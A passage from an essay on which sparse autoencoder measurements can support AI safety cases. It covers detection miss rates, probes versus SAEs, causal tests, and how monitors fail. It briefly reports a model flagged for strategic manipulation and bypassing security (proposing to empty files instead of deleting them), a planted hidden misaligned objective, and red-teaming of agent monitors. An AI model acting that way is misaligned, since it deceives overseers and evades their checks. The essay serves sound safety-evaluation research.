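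These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how well two 500-million-token SAEs would match each other. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. If so, SAEs trained from different random weights would probably match less well.

More data does not always determine which latents an SAE learns. The paper proves that SAEs trained on small and large samples converge on the same latents under certain conditions, including that the training objective has a single best set of latents. Even then, that set may not contain the model's own features. Absorption lowers the number of active latents regardless of the seed, so independent runs can all learn the same absorbed latent.

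## Which measurements should a safety case rely on?

A safety case might cite an SAE as evidence that a latent detects something dangerous, that a latent causes a behaviour, that two models differ in some feature, or that a dangerous feature is absent. These claims can fail in different ways, so they need different evidence. The requirements in the table are inferred from the available studies and are not an accepted standard.

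| Claim | Necessary evidence | Is it sufficient? | Metrics that don't bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A latent detects a dangerous property | Miss and false-alarm rates on new labelled cases, including paraphrases; comparison with a supervised probe | For cases like those tested | MSE, loss recovered, autointerp |
| A latent drives a behaviour | Ablation and steering, with control directions and tests of general ability | For the contexts tested | MSE, autointerp, probing accuracy |
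| Two models differ in a feature | A test for artefacts of the sparsity penalty, then a causal test | For the feature and texts tested | MSE, loss recovered, autointerp |
| A dangerous feature is absent | Low reconstruction error and a known success rate at finding planted features | No | Average autointerp, L0 |

### A latent detects a dangerous property

Suppose a developer wants to use one latent to flag requests for help with nerve agents. The most important number is the miss rate, the share of such requests that the latent fails to flag. The developer collects 300 independent requests that weren't used to choose the latent or its threshold, and the latent flags all of them.

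The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

Finding no misses in 300 cases is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1%. The upper bound for n cases without a miss is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. A single miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

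The bound holds only for independent cases drawn from the same distribution as the requests the detector will receive in use. If the 300 cases were ten paraphrases each of 30 requests, and all the paraphrases of a request passed or failed together, the bound would be 9.5%. If a tenth of real requests came in a language missing from the test, the detector might miss all of those, and the overall miss rate could be nearly 11%. Attackers can raise the miss rate further by searching for wordings that the detector misses.

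*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure of this kind caused by a change of language. One latent in a Gemma Scope SAE seemed to detect mentions of living rooms. It identified English texts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was 0.64, and it was not active on the French phrase. Test sets also need varied wording within each language, since rare latents often switch off under paraphrase. Longer training does not necessarily help. In the widest SAEs that Huang and colleagues trained, rare latents stayed active on 79% of paraphrases after 200,000 training tokens but on only 59% after 10 million.

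### Why MSE and autointerp don't help here

Reconstruction error can change greatly while a latent's miss rate stays the same. Shuffling an SAE's decoder, as Chanin did in a control test, ruins the reconstruction but leaves every latent active on the same inputs.

The miss rate can also change greatly while the reconstruction error barely changes. Suppose the nerve-agent feature is present on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 2% of the activations' variance on those tokens. If the latent missed all of those tokens, and no other latent compensated, the SAE's unexplained variance would rise by about 0.0002 percentage points, too little for a comparison of MSE to reveal the failure.

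The usual autointerp test has a different blind spot, because it rarely includes requests that the latent misses. Its positive examples are all texts that activate the latent, so a missed request could appear only among the 50 or so random texts that don't. If one text in 10,000 is a nerve-agent request, those 50 texts will include one at most 0.5% of the time. The score therefore shows whether texts that activate the latent fit its description, but not how often the latent stays inactive on texts that fit.

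A latent that works well can also have a wrong description. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who searched the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

### False alarms

A detector that catches every dangerous request is still of little use if its alarms are almost always false. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million requests, it flags at most 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.01%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this takes about 30,000 independent harmless cases without a false alarm.

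AUC can hide this problem because it covers all thresholds. If 0.1% of harmless requests score higher than every dangerous one, and the rest score lower, the AUC is 0.999. But a threshold that catches every dangerous request would flag ten harmless requests for each dangerous one. A safety case should therefore give the miss and false-alarm rates at the threshold the developer uses.

### Latents against supervised probes

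A developer with labelled examples can also train a probe directly on the model's activations, without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 classification datasets, using Gemma 2 9B for their main results. For the SAE probes, they trained a classifier on the latents whose average strengths differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. For the baselines, they applied five standard methods to the raw activations.

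They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the baselines improved performance. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plentiful, balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. The probes also generalised worse overall to texts unlike the training data.

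An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this advantage but traced much of it to a weak baseline. When the SAE probes used only the last token of each text, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from several tokens.

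Better reconstruction did not clearly improve probing either. Across eight SAE designs released from 2023 to 2024, newer ones made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks that matter.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 on a task much closer to that of a safety monitor. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training data included four jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals). The final test used different datasets and two new jailbreaks, along with harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

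A linear probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on this final test. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the final test. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered performance by only 0.0018 on new prompts similar to the training data, but by 0.048 on the final test, more than 25 times as much. The reconstructions seem to have lost information that mattered mainly in unfamiliar cases, where a monitor most needs it, and an ordinary test set would barely have revealed the loss.

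The SAE did help find a flaw in the training data. Its latents showed that only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have learned to look for question marks. The team removed such differences before training the final probes, which probably made the linear probe look better. But an SAE may not be necessary to find such flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find a similar one in another dataset, then found it again by looking at the tokens on which an ordinary classifier was most active.

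### Are SAEs for detection or discovery?

Marks argues that these experiments don't really test SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable parts, he says, probes restricted to a few of those parts might not generalise better than ordinary probes. He sees more promise in cases where no available data can separate two things a model might be doing, such as giving the answer it believes and giving the answer it thinks a person wants to hear. A researcher could then decide which latents a classifier may rely on by looking at what they mean. He and his colleagues had used this approach to stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender, without any data that separated the two. He acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words also worked well on that task.

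Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind study, replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. He would have been satisfied with SAE probes that were slightly worse than linear ones, but a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. He thinks most of the good applications of SAEs are in discovery and generating hypotheses.

These are reasonable defences of SAEs as research tools, but they give little support to a claim about detection. Measuring a miss rate requires labelled examples, and a developer who can collect those can usually collect more to train a probe. If there are too few labelled examples to train a probe, the miss rate is probably unknown too. A safety case should therefore rely on an SAE latent as a detector only if the latent matches or beats a supervised probe on the same held-out cases, or catches cases that the probe misses.

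### A latent drives a behaviour

A latent can detect something that the model ignores, so a claim that it drives a behaviour needs interventions. Barez and colleagues define three scores for this purpose:

- Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when researchers ablate the latent. If a model misleads users in 80% of test scenarios normally and in 20% after ablation, necessity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75.
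- Sufficiency is the share of the behaviour that remains when researchers keep the latent and replace the activity of everything else with reference values.
- Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If the same ablation also lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on coding and 10 on arithmetic, specificity is 60/(60 + 30 + 10) = 0.6.

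They recommend repeating the necessity and sufficiency tests with random components. If ablating comparable random latents cuts the rate of misleading answers from 80% to 60%, general disruption may account for a third of the original 60-point drop.

Lee and Heimersheim found that directions drawn uniformly at random disturb GPT-2 less than realistic ones do, so they are too weak a control. Other latents' directions, or differences between real activations, would make a fairer comparison. Subtracting the latent's contribution, f_i d_i, from the original activation is also better than splicing in an edited reconstruction, which would mix the effect of the ablation with the SAE's error. Both recommendations are inferences from the evidence on SAE errors.

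Steering experiments also need a check for general damage. Anthropic tested steering strengths from −20 to 20 and found that, for every feature tested, strengths outside −5 to 5 significantly degraded the model's capabilities. Outside that range, a model might stop misleading users only because it can no longer write coherent text. A safety case should therefore report performance on unrelated tasks at each steering strength it relies on.

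Successful steering is not evidence that a latent detects a feature. In the toy model Bal studied, some latents could steer a feature even though they were never active when it was present. Steering can also push a model into a state it would never enter on its own. Ablation on ordinary inputs is therefore better evidence of what the model normally relies on.

### Two models differ in a feature

A developer might claim that safety training removed a dangerous feature. An L1 crosscoder can falsely show such a difference between the models before and after training, so the developer should apply latent scaling or an equivalent test, then check that the difference affects behaviour.

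Comparing two separately trained SAEs adds another source of false differences. If two training runs on the same model share only about 30% of their latents, as Paulo and Belrose found, the other 70% would look like differences between models even if the models were identical. A sensible control is to train two SAEs on one of the models and count the differences, since none of them can come from the model.

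The claim that training removed a feature needs extra care because the feature may only have weakened. If it falls below the SAE's threshold, its latent stops activating even though the model still represents the feature. A supervised probe trained on the new model's activations can check for this directly. These two checks are also inferences, not established practice.

### A dangerous feature is absent

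Reconstruction error matters here because the missing part of an activation could contain the dangerous feature. Even a low error doesn't rule this out. If an SAE leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, that is as much as 50,000 features like the nerve-agent feature in the earlier example would contribute.

An SAE can also miss most features while explaining most of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial data, and three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

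A short calculation shows how little a failed search is worth at that rate. Suppose that an investigator considers it 50% likely that a model has a certain dangerous feature, and that the SAE would reveal the feature 9% of the time if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

(0.5 × 0.91) / (0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5) ≈ 0.48

If the SAE revealed the feature 90% of the time, the probability would instead fall to about 9%. The strength of the evidence for absence therefore depends on how often the search succeeds, which nobody knows for the features of a real language model.

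One way to estimate how often investigators miss problems is to plant some and see whether they find them. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden, misaligned objective, and four teams investigated it in a blind game, using SAEs, behavioural tests and analysis of the training data, among other techniques. This approach tests the whole investigation, not just the SAE. But the game tested only one planted objective, even though four teams looked for it. If investigators find the only problem planted, the formula for the nerve-agent detector gives a 95% upper bound of 95% on their miss rate. Planted problems may also be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

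A developer can search the reconstruction error for known dangers by training a supervised probe on it. This doesn't help with dangers for which there are no examples, and those dangers are the main reason to want a complete list of features. On present evidence, a safety case could at most claim that a search with a stated success rate on planted problems found nothing.

### How developers use SAE evidence

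Developers appear to have disclosed little about how accurate their SAE latents are, though they have described some uses. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party guide to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated search of transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. The search flagged transcripts in which a latent's activation reached the 99th percentile, and found cases of strategic manipulation and bypassing security. In one case, the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them, while a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words such as "dishonest".

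This is discovery, which needs less validation than an alarm does. A reviewer can read a flagged transcript and judge the behaviour directly, so the finding does not depend on the latent's label being correct. But the search cannot show how many similar cases it missed. Reviewers could estimate this by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If they read 300 and found no problems, up to 1% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain one.

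Interpretability scores are more relevant to discovery, because reviewers use the descriptions to decide what to look at. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each latent's score by how often it is active. Suppose a dictionary has 9,950 latents that score 0.9 and are each active on 0.2% of tokens, and 50 that score 0.5 and are each active on 20%. The simple average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.77, because the lower-scoring latents make up a third of those active on a typical token.

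*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system for monitoring OpenAI's own agents that starts with activation probes. A model then reviews the agents' behaviour, followed by an investigative agent, further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has red-teamers try to defeat the monitoring. Tests like these can directly measure what a monitor misses, whichever internal signals it uses.

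OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader set of protections that combines alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's earlier *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

### A proposed framework for evaluation

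Barez and colleagues propose evaluating all interpretability methods on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Priority for SAEs |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a latent's estimated importance matches the effect of intervening on it |
| Completeness | Reconstruction error and loss recovered |
| Stability | Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds |
| Causal validity | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity |
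| Human interpretability | Whether different people and models describe a latent in the same way |

In their protocol, researchers first define the behaviour of interest and choose baselines, such as random directions and supervised probes. They then report results on all five dimensions, including failures. If researchers had routinely used these baselines, they would have identified many of the weak results described above much earlier.

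The framework suits a comparison of methods better than a safety case. Barez and colleagues expect a strong method to do well on all five dimensions, but a detector can be excellent without being interpretable, as the linear probe for harmful intent was. Agreement between seeds also matters less for a detector, because a developer deploys one SAE and its miss rate doesn't depend on what another training run would have learned. Stability under paraphrase does affect the miss rate, but the survey lists it as a priority for circuits and steering vectors, not for SAEs.

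The survey's closest equivalent to a detection rate is "behavioural coverage", the share of relevant prompts on which intervening on a component has at least a minimum effect. This measures the component's influence on the model, so it can't replace a count of missed cases.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the pass marks for such scores may have little theoretical basis. For a detector, the pass mark can be based on the intended use. If a developer expects 1,000 dangerous requests a year and can tolerate ten getting through, the detector must miss no more than 1% of them.
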